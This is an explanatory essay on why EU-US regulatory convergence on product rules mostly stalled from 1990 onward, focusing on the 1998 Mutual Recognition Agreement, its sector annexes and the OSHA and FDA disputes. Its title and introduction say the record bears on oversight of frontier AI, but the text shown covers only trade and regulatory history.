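# Why EU-US regulatory convergence stalled, and what the record predicts for oversight of frontier AI

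## What does regulatory convergence mean, and what have the EU and the United States tried?

Regulatory convergence means that two jurisdictions make their product rules more similar, or keep different rules but agree to accept each other's rules, tests or inspections. The European Union and the United States have pursued it since 1990 in sectors including medicines, leisure boats, cars and chemicals. Most of the attempts stalled and a few worked. The trade at stake, in goods and services, was worth about €1.8 trillion in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement* (2026). The record of these attempts is also relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because EU and US officials are each building their own ways of checking such models.

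### Why one truck needs two approvals

A non-tariff barrier is a rule or procedure, other than a customs duty, that raises the cost of trade. *Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation* (Ahearn 2009), a background report for the US Congress, gives an example from the car industry. An American maker of light trucks looked into selling a model in Europe and found that its body broke a European rule on how far exterior edges may project. The United States had no comparable rule. Redesigning the truck would have cost too much, so the maker never exported it. The maker then planned another model with Europe in mind from the start, which took 100 unique parts, an extra $42 million in development and 130 more people, with no change in the truck's safety performance. These figures came from a trade association, so they reflect one company's experience as the industry chose to present it.

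European authorities had no duty to accept the truck just because Americans could drive it legally at home. Under national treatment, the basic principle of trade law that applied, a country must not hold foreign goods to harsher rules than domestic ones. It may otherwise set whatever standards it thinks right, as Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005) explain in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*. A truck built in Germany faced the same edge rule, so keeping the American truck out was not discrimination.

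Politics also discourages regulators from relying on foreign agencies. Chase (2021), in *Reframing and Energizing Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that regulators answer to elected politicians at home, who will blame them if a product hurts someone. Trusting a foreign agency's judgment is a weak defence before an angry legislature.

The two sets of rules also do not always protect people equally well. Large American pickups such as the Ram 1500 and the Ford F-150 lack EU type approval, the approval of a whole model before it goes on sale. Importers bring them in through a case-by-case route, which the Commission has been revising. The trade publication WardsAuto quotes Lucien Mathieu of the campaign group Transport & Environment as saying that these trucks fail European pedestrian-protection rules and that letting in more of them would cost lives. Mathieu adds that the Toyota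 Hilux and the Ford Ranger already meet those rules. Whether a product is safe in both markets can therefore be in dispute, and a regulator who asks for a second test may have a reason beyond habit.

### Forms of cooperation, from weakest to strongest

Regulators can reduce this duplication in several ways, usually ranked from those that leave each side's decisions alone to those that bind them. Ahearn warns that the lines between these categories can be arbitrary.

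Information exchange is the weakest form. Officials meet, share data and warn each other about planned rules. This might have kept the edge rule from differing, but it would not have helped the truck maker once the rule existed. By Ahearn's account, most transatlantic cooperation up to 2009 was of this kind.

Reliance goes further. A regulator uses a foreign regulator's work but still makes its own final decision. IMDRF (2025), a draft guide from the international forum of medical device regulators, adopts the World Health Organization's definition, under which one authority "gives significant weight to assessments performed by another". A regulator can do this without a treaty and without asking for anything in return. IMDRF (2026), the final version, notes that the relying authority usually still has some work to do, even in a shortened procedure based on reliance.

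Next comes the recognition of conformity assessment, meaning the testing, inspection and certification that show whether a product meets a rule. Governments usually arrange this through a mutual recognition agreement (MRA). The authorities in country A designate laboratories and certifiers, known as conformity assessment bodies, and country B confirms that they are competent and know B's requirements. These bodies can then test goods against B's rules, and B admits the goods without testing them again. The same applies in reverse.

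An MRA does not change either side's rules. In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a study for the OECD (a body of mostly rich economies), Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) stress that the importing country gives up none of its safety objectives and need not alter its procedures. A clause in the 1998 EU-US agreement explicitly rules out reading it as recognition of the other side's standards, though the name often misleads people on this point. If an MRA had covered the light truck, an American laboratory could have certified it for Europe, saving the maker a round of tests, but the maker would still have needed all 100 special parts. The study concludes that differences between rules cause most of the cost of such barriers, and an ordinary MRA leaves those differences in place.

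Equivalence applies to the rules themselves, one product at a time. The importing country decides that the other side's objectives and checks are as good as its own, though not identical, and is free to decide otherwise. The EU and the United States treat each other's organic food labels this way. Chase lists organic labels and the airworthiness of large aircraft as cases of mutual recognition, and calls mutual recognition the highest level of cooperation. Chase uses the term more loosely than the OECD study does, which explains why one writer can count many transatlantic successes where another counts almost none.

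Under mutual recognition of rules, each side lets in products that meet the other side's rules, unless someone can justify an exception. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe this as a transfer of regulatory authority, under agreed conditions, from the country where the product is sold to the country it comes from. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases of it for goods, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand.

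Mutual recognition inside the EU and between Australia and New Zealand is backed by law and shared institutions. Within the EU, goods have a legal right of free movement, which the Commission enforces, and a common court can overrule member states. Harmonised law covers the riskier products. Australia and New Zealand, whose regulators are the closest pair outside the EU, could build on a 1983 trade agreement, a shared legal heritage and a joint council of ministers that votes on common standards. Goods that can legally be sold in one country can be sold in the other, but the two governments permanently exempt some products, including road vehicles, medicines and other therapeutic goods, and hazardous chemicals.

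This makes a statement from August 2025 look very ambitious. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), the two sides declared that for cars they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards". Taken literally, that means recognizing each other's rules, which only the EU and the Australia-New Zealand pair have managed. Experts told Noble, in *Here's what reciprocal recognition of U.S., EU vehicle regulations could mean*, that it might also make it easier for Chinese brands to enter the United States. Only weeks before, the Commission had described something much smaller, close to an MRA, to worried civil society groups. The European Cyclists' Federation's *European Commission reneges on road safety promises* quotes the Commission's reply, which described easing conformity assessment, for instance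 through partial recognition of test results where the two sides' requirements are identical.

Harmonisation, finally, means that both jurisdictions adopt the same rule or standard. It ranks highest because at least one side has to rewrite its law and because it removes the cause of the duplication, so the truck maker would build one truck. Matching rules also make it much easier for each side to accept the other's tests. The MRA on ships' equipment between the EU and the United States was built on rules of the International Maritime Organization that both already applied. Most finished goods have no common international standard to start from.

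### Two systems of control

The EU and the United States also differ in who checks products. For many industrial goods, including machinery, toys and medical devices, EU lawmakers set the safety objectives and leave the technical detail to voluntary European standards. Manufacturers put the CE mark on products that meet the requirements. For many lower-risk goods, the manufacturer issues a supplier's declaration of conformity and keeps a technical file that the authorities can ask to see. Riskier goods need a certificate from a notified body. These conformity assessment bodies are mostly private, compete for customers across the EU, and are supervised by national accreditation bodies. Cars must instead meet detailed specifications in EU law and receive type approval before sale. National governments, rather than the Commission, do most of the enforcing.

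In the United States, Congress passes a statute and gives an agency broad power to implement it. The agency publishes each proposed rule with its supporting analysis, takes public comments, and later enforces the rule itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers electrical equipment in workplaces, uses outside laboratories that it vets itself. The United States is often more cautious than the EU in these sectors. Chase notes that it does not accept suppliers' declarations for electrical appliances that the EU counts as low risk, and usually takes far longer to approve medicines that Europeans already use.

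This difference affects negotiations. The Commission runs trade policy and also proposes the internal market's rules, so it can negotiate a deal and then propose the rules needed to carry it out. The US Trade Representative and the Commerce Department can bring agency heads into the talks, Ahearn writes, but have no authority to overhaul what the agencies do, and Congress has usually given those agencies neither a mandate nor money for transatlantic work. American regulators also find it hard to rely on EU approvals, because to trust an "EU" certificate or inspection, the FDA has to trust the national authorities behind it, and the EU now has 27 member states.

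### The efforts from 1990 to 2026

The newest effort in the table is unfinished. The European Commission's *The EU-US trade deal*, last updated in July 2026, reports that the EU has carried out its main tariff commitments and that the two sides are working on car standards and the recognition of product checks. EU trade ministers discussed transatlantic cooperation with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, on 30 November 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) lists no result.

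| Date | Effort and aim | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Transatlantic Declaration: a statement of good intent | No firm proposals | Correia de Brito and colleagues |
| 1990 | Commission-FDA memorandum on good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines | Yielded little | Correia de Brito and colleagues |
| 1995 | New Transatlantic Agenda and Marketplace: closer economic ties | Put political weight behind the MRA talks | Correia de Brito and colleagues |
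| 1997 | Joint principles of good regulation | Began formal cooperation between regulators | Chase |
| 1998 | MRA: accept each other's assessments in six sectors | Two of six sectoral annexes in operation by 2016 | Correia de Brito and colleagues |
| 1998 | Transatlantic Economic Partnership: early consultation on new rules | Non-binding exchanges among agencies | Ahearn |
| 2000 and 2016 | Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield: EU acceptance of US data protection practices | EU Court of Justice struck down both | Chase |
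| 2004 | MRA on marine equipment | Concluded on the basis of shared international rules | Correia de Brito and colleagues |
| 2004 | Roadmap for Regulatory Cooperation: activities in 15 sectors | More dialogue; many companies saw no material gain | Ahearn |
| 2005 | High-Level Regulatory Cooperation Forum: common methods for judging risks and costs | Absorbed into the 2007 council | Chase |
| 2007 | Transatlantic Economic Council: political pressure on regulators | Three meetings by August 2009, with changes to its structure already under discussion | Ahearn |
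| 2013 | Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP): a trade treaty with regulatory cooperation | Stalled by January 2017, never signed | Chase |
| 2017 | Revised medicines annex to the 1998 MRA: accept each other's factory inspections | In operation; drug ingredient production counts among the successes | Chase |
| 2021 | Trade and Technology Council: ten work areas, AI standards among them | Steered clear of data transfers and food safety | Chase |
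| 2025 | Joint Statement: recognise car standards, widen conformity assessment, negotiate a cybersecurity MRA | Car standards and product checks still in progress in July 2026 | European Commission |

### What "stalled" means

EU-US regulatory convergence has stalled in different ways. Governments signed some agreements that never operated, such as the 1998 annex on electrical safety. TTIP negotiators worked for more than three years without reaching an agreement. Other arrangements operated for a time and then stopped, such as the annex on recreational boats, which ran from June 2000 until 2006, when a revised EU directive added emissions and noise requirements that the annex did not cover.

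An agreement's legal status is a poor guide to whether it works. As of 2016 neither side had suspended or terminated the electrical safety annex, so it looked as active legally as the telecoms annex, but only the telecoms annex worked. An agreement works if a certificate or inspection report from one side spares a company from needing a second one on the other. Talks that are still open, such as those on car standards, do not yet count as stalled. Regulators can also keep cooperating after an agreement stalls, as they did on medical devices after that annex failed.

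## What did the 1998 Mutual Recognition Agreement achieve?

The 1998 MRA covered six sectors. By 2016 it worked in two of them, telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (the requirement that electrical devices not interfere with one another). Correia de Brito and colleagues estimate that these two sectors covered about a fifth of the trade the governments had hoped to ease. Much of the trouble began in the negotiations, when the Commission tied sectors with willing regulators to sectors with reluctant ones.

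### How six sectors came to share one agreement

The talks grew out of American companies' fear in the second half of the 1980s that the EU, which was removing regulatory barriers between its member states, would become a "Fortress Europe", easy to trade within but hard to enter. In 1989 the US Commerce Secretary, Robert Mosbacher, proposed that Americans get a seat in European standard-setting. The Europeans declined, and the two sides' standards bodies only exchanged information about projects in progress (Egan 2000, *Mutual Recognition and Standard-Setting*).

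Certification was the more practical problem, because every notified body was in Europe. An American maker of riskier goods had to go abroad for its certificate, while its European rivals could use a certifier nearby. Some American laboratories got round this by doing testing under contract for notified bodies, but the contracts were cumbersome and did not protect the manufacturer from further checks. Nicolaidis and Shaffer note that inside the EU, the term "mutual recognition agreement" first meant a private contract between certifiers, and only later a treaty between governments.

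On 21 September 1992 EU ministers gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate mutual recognition agreements with outside countries. The Commission wanted foreign governments to vouch for their own laboratories, as member states did for theirs. The United States had no central system for doing so. Several federal agencies and many private companies each ran their own testing, and European exporters complained that this made the American market much harder for them to enter than the European market was for Americans.

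Those complaints shaped the choice of sectors. American telecoms firms wanted a deal, but one on telecoms alone would have helped American exporters most. In 1995 the Commission therefore added medicines, medical devices and electrical safety, where it expected European firms to gain. Negotiators started with eleven sectors and ended with six. The Americans wanted to finish each sector as it became ready, but the Europeans insisted on a single package so that negotiators could trade losses in one sector for gains in another.

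Trade negotiators routinely exchange concessions on tariffs, which works because governments control their tariffs. The concessions in the 1998 agreement had to come from regulators, and the Commerce Department, which led the American side, could not order them to make any. Officials had already proposed a pilot programme of regulatory cooperation in 1994, for sectors such as mobile satellite communications, but abandoned it because American agencies feared for their autonomy.

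Companies pressed governments for an agreement in a way that the negotiators could not. From 1995, chief executives from both sides met in the Trans-Atlantic Business Dialogue (TABD), which proposed joint positions on technical questions to governments. Its motto was "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". Its members had money at stake. About half of the $110 billion of American exports to the EU needed some form of European certification, according to a business estimate that Egan cites, and advocates estimated that an MRA could save $1.5 billion or more. Some companies also saw a chance to force reform on American agencies that they found slow and costly, which gave any agency that knew this another reason to be wary.

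The talks publicly stalled over medicines in the autumn of 1996. The Commission refused to drop the lagging sectors, so all six sectors stalled. Egan notes that such situations came to be called the "hostage syndrome".

The TABD helped break the deadlock. It pressed both governments to save the package, and American companies persuaded Congress to put a clause supporting MRAs into its 1997 reform of medicines law. The US government praised the TABD's role in draft press guidance from June 1997, which Kervill later reposted to a mailing list of product safety engineers (*MRA US-EU*). Egan gives more weight to politics in Washington. Republicans in Congress were trying to reform the FDA, which they considered too cautious and bureaucratic, and the FDA was short of resources and could use European inspectors for some of its foreign inspections.

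Both explanations can be true, but the FDA did not conclude under either that European inspections were as good as its own. The negotiators left that question to a three-year trial period, and the two sides signed the agreement in London on 18 May 1998. Consumer organisations remained wary of mutual recognition. TACD (2001), a briefing from a transatlantic network of consumer groups, pointed out that industry had promoted it heavily because it could cut companies' costs.

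### What the text promised

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* left both sides' rules in place, so at most a company could have both sets of tests done in one laboratory close to home. This fell well short of President Bill Clinton's version of the motto, "one standard, one test, one time". The press guidance was more careful and described testing a product at home for "part if not all" of the foreign requirements.

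Under the agreement, an American maker of cordless phones could have an American laboratory test its phones for sale in Germany. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the designating authorities named in the telecoms annex, first checks the laboratory and designates it as competent to test against European rules. The US government sends the laboratory's name to the EU, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose it. The EU can oppose it only with documented evidence against the laboratory's competence or compliance. If it does, the laboratory stays off the list, and a Joint Committee may have it checked. Each side has one vote on the committee, and decisions need both. Once listed, the laboratory tests the phone against the European requirements, and German regulators must accept the result without retesting. The same process applies in reverse to German phones sold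 in the United States.

None of this bound anyone until the end of a confidence-building period, when regulators checked the other side's assessors before relying on them. During this period, telecoms regulators had to evaluate real test reports from the other side and answer applicants within six weeks. The annex then took effect unless one side documented that the conditions for this had not been met.

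Each side could also limit or end its commitments in several ways. If one side challenged a listed laboratory and the committees could not agree, the challenger could have the laboratory taken off the list after a few weeks. Regulators could still pull any unsafe product from the market, but had to inform the other side within fifteen days. A government that lost market access because the other side broke its obligations could suspend its own obligations under the relevant annex, and either side could end an annex with six months' notice.

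The treaty set up no arbitrator. If a regulator refused to cooperate, the other government could only hold consultations and then retaliate or leave. This probably made the agreement easier to sign, but it also meant the annexes depended on the goodwill of the agencies that had to run them.

The table gives each annex's confidence-building period from the treaty and its outcome, mostly from Correia de Brito and colleagues.

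| Annex | Confidence-building period | Main US regulator | Outcome by 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Operating since 14 December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | FCC | Operating since 14 December 2000 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | OSHA | Never operated |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | Coast Guard | Operated from 1 June 2000 to 2006 |
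| Medicines (factory inspections) | 3 years | FDA | Never operated in its 1998 form |
| Medical devices | 3 years, later extended by 2 | FDA | Defunct since 2003 |

### Telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility: a willing regulator

The two annexes under the FCC started on time or within two weeks of schedule. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 conformity assessment bodies for telecoms equipment and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. The EU had designated a similar number for electromagnetic compatibility.

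The FCC had several reasons to accept the agreement. The market for telecoms equipment was becoming global and relied increasingly on international standards, so the FCC was familiar with the kind of work European laboratories did. American manufacturers also wanted the deal. In 1998, under pressure from American business and partly following the European model, the FCC began to let private bodies test and certify telecoms equipment, which made accepting private certifiers abroad a smaller change. The annexes also made the FCC a designating authority alongside NIST, so it could help choose the American bodies.

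Even so, the electrical safety dispute could have held up the telecoms and electromagnetic annexes. Each would start only after "a representative number" of bodies had won recognition under the electrical safety annex, which in turn delayed the listing of any European laboratory until the other two annexes had started. The link gave the Commission leverage, because the sectors American exporters cared about would have to wait for OSHA.

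OSHA did not do its part, but the two FCC annexes started anyway. The second decision listed in the US Trade Representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* amended the transitional arrangements for these two annexes. It presumably loosened the link between them and OSHA's part of the agreement. If so, the Commission gave up its best leverage before the electrical dispute reached its peak.

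Later reforms removed much of the need for the annexes. The EU relaxed its telecoms rules to allow suppliers' declarations in 1998 and did the same for electromagnetic compatibility in 2004. American manufacturers then no longer needed a certificate from either an American or a European body. The agreement still helps European goods going to the United States, and it continues to operate at a low level. The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 59/2018 of the Joint Committee* (2018) and *Decision No 69/2019 of the Joint Committee* (2020) both dealt with the listing of bodies for electromagnetic compatibility.

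### Electrical safety: who decides whether a laboratory is good enough?

OSHA allows employers to use certain products only if an approved laboratory has certified them. *Fair Trade*, in the trade magazine EC&M, counts 37 such types of product, with electrical equipment the largest group. The EU accepts a supplier's declaration for most low-voltage equipment, so American manufacturers could already sell it there without a laboratory's certification, while European manufacturers needed an OSHA-approved laboratory to certify theirs for American workplaces.

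This made the annex lopsided. It gave Europeans a valuable benefit, OSHA's approval of their laboratories, but gave Americans only an assurance that a European authority challenging an American product would accept an American laboratory's report in the product's defence. OSHA stood to gain nothing and would have to trust laboratories that 15 European governments had picked.

The agreement also only partly settled the main question of who decided which laboratories to recognise. One clause obliged OSHA to rely on European authorities for on-site reviews of European laboratories. Another required every application to include a complete assessment under OSHA's own procedures, and left final consent to the United States "exercising its authority under its law". OSHA could read this as confirming that the decision was its alone.

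Applications then came in from all 15 member states, largely in languages other than English. The EU had passed them on without much review. OSHA rejected a number of them because of the language or because documents were missing. It insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and in October 2000 it began charging a fee for the work. The treaty allowed fees in proportion to a service, but it barred either side from charging for assessment work that the other had done. The fee's legality therefore depended on the larger dispute over whether OSHA was entitled to repeat the site reviews.

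The Europeans had the better case on site visits, because that clause is clear. OSHA had a point about the applications, since the annex called for complete files and many were incomplete. A joint committee existed to settle such disputes, but Correia de Brito and colleagues found signs that its members cooperated very little, and note that a properly functioning committee could have dealt with the language problems and missing documents.

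The EU suspended all its obligations under the annex on 21 January 2003. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) states that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising European bodies, so European products had lost market access. It also states that the United States had failed to maintain an authority able to carry out the annex, mainly because OSHA would not rely on European site assessments. Correia de Brito and colleagues write that neither side suspended or terminated the annex, but they are mistaken about the suspension. The EU did not terminate the annex, and it told the Commission to continue talks and report back within three years.

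The suspension was weak retaliation because American exporters had hardly needed the annex. When an instrument manufacturer on the engineers' mailing list asked whether to worry about the suspension, Kervill, who worked for a product safety company, replied that the European marking rules were older than the MRA and that companies would go back to them. That is one consultant's opinion, but it fits the terms of the annex.

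The Commission then asked OSHA to accept suppliers' declarations for some electrical products. This was a bigger request than the MRA, which would have had OSHA trust European laboratories, because OSHA would now have to do without laboratories before sale and rely on checks afterwards. OSHA asked for public comment on the idea in October 2008 (OSHA 2010) and rejected it in December 2010. The agency's head, David Michaels, called the existing system reliable and cost-effective, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*.

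### Recreational boats: an annex that few people used

There was very little demand for the annex on recreational boats, although no regulator blocked it. The US Coast Guard already let builders certify their own boats, so European exporters had little to gain. The EU required a notified body's certificate, which American exporters could in principle have obtained at home, but most stayed with the European certifiers they had worked with for years under the old subcontracting arrangements. Only one American body, the testing company UL, applied to take part, and in April 2012 the Commission still listed none.

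The boat annex stopped working in 2006, after the EU added noise and emission limits for boats. Under a clause in the telecoms annex, changes in either side's law took effect in the annex on the same day as at home, and the two sides then updated the text. The boat annex cited the EU's 1994 directive and had no such clause. The two sides could have updated it through the Joint Committee, but it had so few users that it is hard to see who would have pushed for that.

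### How much trade the agreement reached

The one-fifth figure uses 1995 trade flows, which Correia de Brito and colleagues took from a case study of the negotiations by Devereaux, Lawrence and Watkins (2006), and it excludes boats. Telecoms equipment made up around 23% of the flows on the American side and around 12% on the European side, so the part of the deal that worked mattered more to the Americans. The sectors the Commission had added in 1995 to even out the gains were the ones that failed. The US press guidance had advertised more than $50 billion in two-way trade, a fifth of which would be about $10 billion.

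Even the one-fifth figure is best read as an upper limit, because it counts all trade in the sectors where the agreement worked, whether or not exporters used it. Governments rarely publish figures on how much companies use MRAs. Large exporters with a regular certifier have little reason to switch, because that certifier already knows their products and can test a new variant quickly. Correia de Brito and colleagues expect the main users to be newcomers, occasional exporters and small firms. The treaty's preamble also singles out small and medium-sized businesses, but it is hard to justify the agreement by its benefits to them without knowing how many used it.

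The MRA also had effects that the trade figures don't capture. The FDA, like the FCC, opened some of its testing to private bodies in 1998, and NIST set up a programme to oversee private laboratories. Correia de Brito and colleagues connect these reforms to the MRA, though American companies were asking for them anyway and the agreement may only have helped. Other governments also copied the MRA's legal form. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand used the same approach in five sectors and worked well, although little trade went through them, so the design could evidently work where regulators were willing.

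By 2004 the Commission had decided against any further agreement of this type with the United States and against adding sectors to the existing one, according to a staff paper that Correia de Brito and colleagues summarise. The Commission had found that political agreements could not guarantee results when an independent agency had to carry them out. In future it would pursue MRAs only where the two sides had first aligned their rules and the agencies in charge were interested. The marine equipment agreement, which the two sides had concluded that April for 49 types of product, already met the first condition.

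## Why did mutual recognition of medical device assessments never begin?

Mutual recognition of medical device assessments never began because the MRA's device annex required both sides to agree first on a list of competent assessors, and they never did. The MRA gave them three years, starting in December 1998, and they later added two more. The FDA insisted on judging European certifiers itself, and by December 2002 it had cleared two of them for trial work. It had no new money for the job, and few companies stood to gain much from mutual recognition.

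### What the annex would have allowed

A European certifier could have audited a manufacturer's quality system (how it designs, makes and checks its products) for the FDA. These audits could have covered devices of any risk class, except laboratory diagnostics. The certifier could also have reviewed some products before sale under the American 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

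Product reviews covered only devices listed in the annex. The annex, codified in the US Code of Federal Regulations as *Specific Sector Provisions for Medical Devices* (2006), lists hearing aids, dental handpieces, denture adhesive and enema kits among its low-risk devices. It excluded Class III, the highest American risk class, which includes pacemakers, unless both sides agreed to add a product.

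The telecoms annex required a regulator to accept a listed laboratory's result, but under the device annex it would only "normally endorse" a listed body's report. The FDA expected to endorse most reports, but it could ask questions, request a new inspection or do one itself, and it kept the final decision on every 510(k). *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998) is the FDA rule that put the annex into American law. In it, the agency explained that it had to keep this power "as a matter of law and policy", and that the deal was possible partly because the Europeans accepted this. The arrangement was closer to reliance than to what the MRA promised for telecoms.

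American bodies could have assessed devices against EU rules in the same way, but they could not have issued the EU certificate. They would have sent their reports to a notified body chosen by the manufacturer, which would have reviewed them and certified the product. An American maker of hearing aids would therefore still have needed a notified body in Europe after hiring an assessor at home.

### Five years of confidence building

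The telecoms annex took effect by default, but the device annex could not start without an agreed list of assessment bodies. Officials were to draw up the list in the last six months of the confidence-building period, naming bodies that had shown their competence through "a sufficient number of adequate reports". The text did not specify how many reports were sufficient, and both sides had to consent to each listing.

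Most of the dates below come from *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), FDA's fourth annual progress report on the annex, written with NIST and the Commission.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 December 1998 | The annex takes effect and the three-year period begins |
| 3 October 2000 | The FDA publishes a draft implementation plan that it has not accepted |
| 30 November 2001 | The Joint Committee adds 24 months, as neither side is ready to list any body |
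| 11 January 2002 | The FDA verifies that SGS Yarsley, a British certifier, meets its criteria |
| June 2002 | The FDA sponsors training in London, which one European auditor and two officials attend |
| 29 July 2002 | The FDA verifies a German certifier, TÜV Product Service |
| November 2002 | The FDA asks the American bodies for more details of their legal status, staff and management |
| Year to 1 December 2002 | The FDA and European certifiers carry out six joint audits, and SGS Yarsley does two inspections alone |

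Under the draft plan, six joint audits would be enough to train only two European auditors. Each auditor would join an inspection led by an FDA trainer, lead a second with the trainer's help, and do a third unaided while the trainer watched. Every joint inspection also needed a manufacturer willing to hire a certifier for a visit that an FDA trainer would attend anyway.

Verification meant that SGS Yarsley and TÜV Product Service met the FDA's criteria for taking part. To put them on the final list, the FDA still had to decide whether their work was equivalent to its own. The American bodies were even further behind. Nearly four years into the process, the FDA was still asking them basic questions, and in September 2002 its officials went to Brussels to discuss what qualifications the Europeans expected the American bodies to have.

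### How the annex lapsed

Neither side appears to have ended the annex formally. The extra 24 months ran out in December 2003. Two months earlier, FDA's *Third Party Inspections* (2003) still described the annex as something that would become operational once each side could list a significant number of bodies. The annex required a progress report for each year of the transition, but an FDA list archived in January 2009 ends with the fourth. Officials therefore seem to have stopped the work during 2003 and let the deadline pass, which fits the date that Correia de Brito and colleagues give.

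The legal text remained in place for many years after the work ended. The full title of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Reports* (2020) still included device audits and product reviews. This may be why *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector* (Lee-Makiyama and Brandt, 2016), a policy brief from a trade think tank, described the annex as if European manufacturers were using it. The FDA's record shows that the annex never reached that stage.

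### Why the two sides never agreed on a list

The FDA's legal duties made each listing laborious. By 2000 the Commission and the FDA were arguing over who would judge the certifiers, much as the EU and OSHA were over electrical laboratories. The FDA's *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000) has a companion volume on joint audits that describes the dispute. After the first few auditors had qualified, the Commission wanted a certifier and its national authority to approve the rest. The FDA wanted to approve them too, because it said the law required it to assess anyone who worked on its behalf. It also wanted to assess a certifier on its own whenever it had reasonable grounds for concern about public health, but the Commission would have allowed this only if the national authority was unavailable.

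The FDA had a better case than OSHA. The electrical annex obliged OSHA to rely on European authorities for site reviews, but the device annex made equivalence a joint decision, so the FDA could lawfully withhold its consent. Still, its legal duties allowed it to list European certifiers. In 1998 it had told the public that it expected to find some of them competent and to endorse most of their reports.

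The two sides lost much of their first three years because they had no joint plan. According to a communiqué from the TABD, the business group that had promoted the MRA, regulators had promised in 1999 to finish one by early December of that year. The main volume of FDA's *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000) came out as a draft for comment 22 months into a 36-month period. Some of the FDA's objections were small, such as a missing definition and a request to invite consumer representatives to meetings. The Commission's draft left the procedure for product reviews "to be developed", though the FDA already had one for its side. In *Two-year delay for EU-US MRA (mutual recognition agreement)*, the trade publication Clinica blamed the extension on "a series of delays and disputes". But joint audits went ahead in 2002, and two extra years still did not produce a list,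 so the lack of a plan explains the delay better than it explains the failure.

Money was a more lasting problem. The FDA wanted the annex because it hoped to send fewer inspectors to Europe, but it first had to assign inspectors to check the Europeans. Congress gave it no extra funding for this. *FDA Confronts Mutual Recognition Reality* (Dickinson, 1997), a column in a device industry magazine, reported an official estimate that the transition would take up to 50 full-time staff from a field organisation with 1,100 investigators and a shrinking budget. That figure covered the MRA's inspection work in general, so devices would have needed only part of it. Still, the FDA promised in 1998 only to do what its resources permitted.

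Critics also objected to the certifiers. TACD, the consumer network, called the device annex "unacceptable" in 2001 because it handed public duties to private bodies in another country, and predicted that companies would shop around for the most lenient certifier. A notified body known for being difficult may lose customers. Lee-Makiyama and Brandt reply that public funding does not guarantee impartiality either, and that the FDA drew about 35% of its funding from company fees.

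The FDA was willing to use private assessors but objected to leaving their supervision to someone else. In 1996 it had begun a pilot that let outside reviewers examine some 510(k) applications in the United States, and it planned to apply the same competence and conflict-of-interest criteria to European reviewers. Its objection gained some support after the annex had lapsed, when the French company PIP was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The scandal showed that European certification could miss a serious fraud, and the EU responded by requiring unannounced audits of manufacturers.

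American companies' campaign to reform the FDA made the negotiations harder. In late May 1997, as negotiators tried to finish the MRA in time for President Clinton's visit to Europe, members of Congress were introducing bills to reform the agency. One would have opened most device reviews to third parties. Dickinson reported that FDA enforcement staff thought the MRA's wording too loose, and that Jacques Santer, the Commission's president, had complained to Clinton about obstruction by American agencies. At one point the White House ordered the FDA to salvage the device talks after a week of little progress, according to Clinica's *FDA summoned over failed mutual recognition agreement (MRA) talks*.

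This pressure may have left the FDA's staff with little enthusiasm for the annex, but there is not much evidence that it caused the annex to fail after 1998. The agency's leaders supported the annex. Deputy commissioner Sharon Smith Holston could not conceive of a future FDA without such an agreement with Europe. The campaign probably hurt the annex more by succeeding. The 1997 reform law wrote the pilot into statute, and the FDA then exempted a number of lower-risk devices from 510(k) review. These changes gave American companies much of the reform they wanted and left fewer products for the annex to cover.

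Weak demand probably mattered as much as the FDA's caution. American manufacturers were already doing well in Europe. Daigle and Torsekar (2019), in *The EU Medical Device Regulation and the U.S. Medical Device Industry*, cite estimates that a high-risk device took at most nine months to reach the European market, compared with up to 30 months in the United States. European manufacturers had more to gain from a local reviewer, but local review would have covered only simpler products, and the FDA would still have made the decision. When the FDA held a course in London, close to many of the certifiers who needed it, only one of their auditors came.

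The device annex of the EU's agreement with Canada also reached the end of its confidence-building period with neither side ready, as Medtech Insight's *EU - Canada MRA (mutual recognition agreement) delayed* reported. American law and politics therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Proving that a foreign certifier can apply another country's device rules is slow and costly for any regulator, and an annex that covers mostly simple products brings the regulator little benefit.

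### What replaced the annex

The FDA first replaced the annex with its own programme. An October 2002 law required the agency to accredit private inspectors for eligible manufacturers of Class II and III devices. The FDA could now choose the inspectors without the consent of the EU or any member state.

Cooperation between the two sides moved to wider groups. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, conclude that near-global cooperation without a treaty had overtaken the narrow device deal. Much of this cooperation went through the Global Harmonization Task Force, in which regulators and companies wrote common guidance on audits, applications and accident reports. The annex had already committed both sides to use the task force's work where possible. The task force disbanded in 2012, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) took over. The forum's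 guidance is not binding, so regulators can adopt the parts that suit them.

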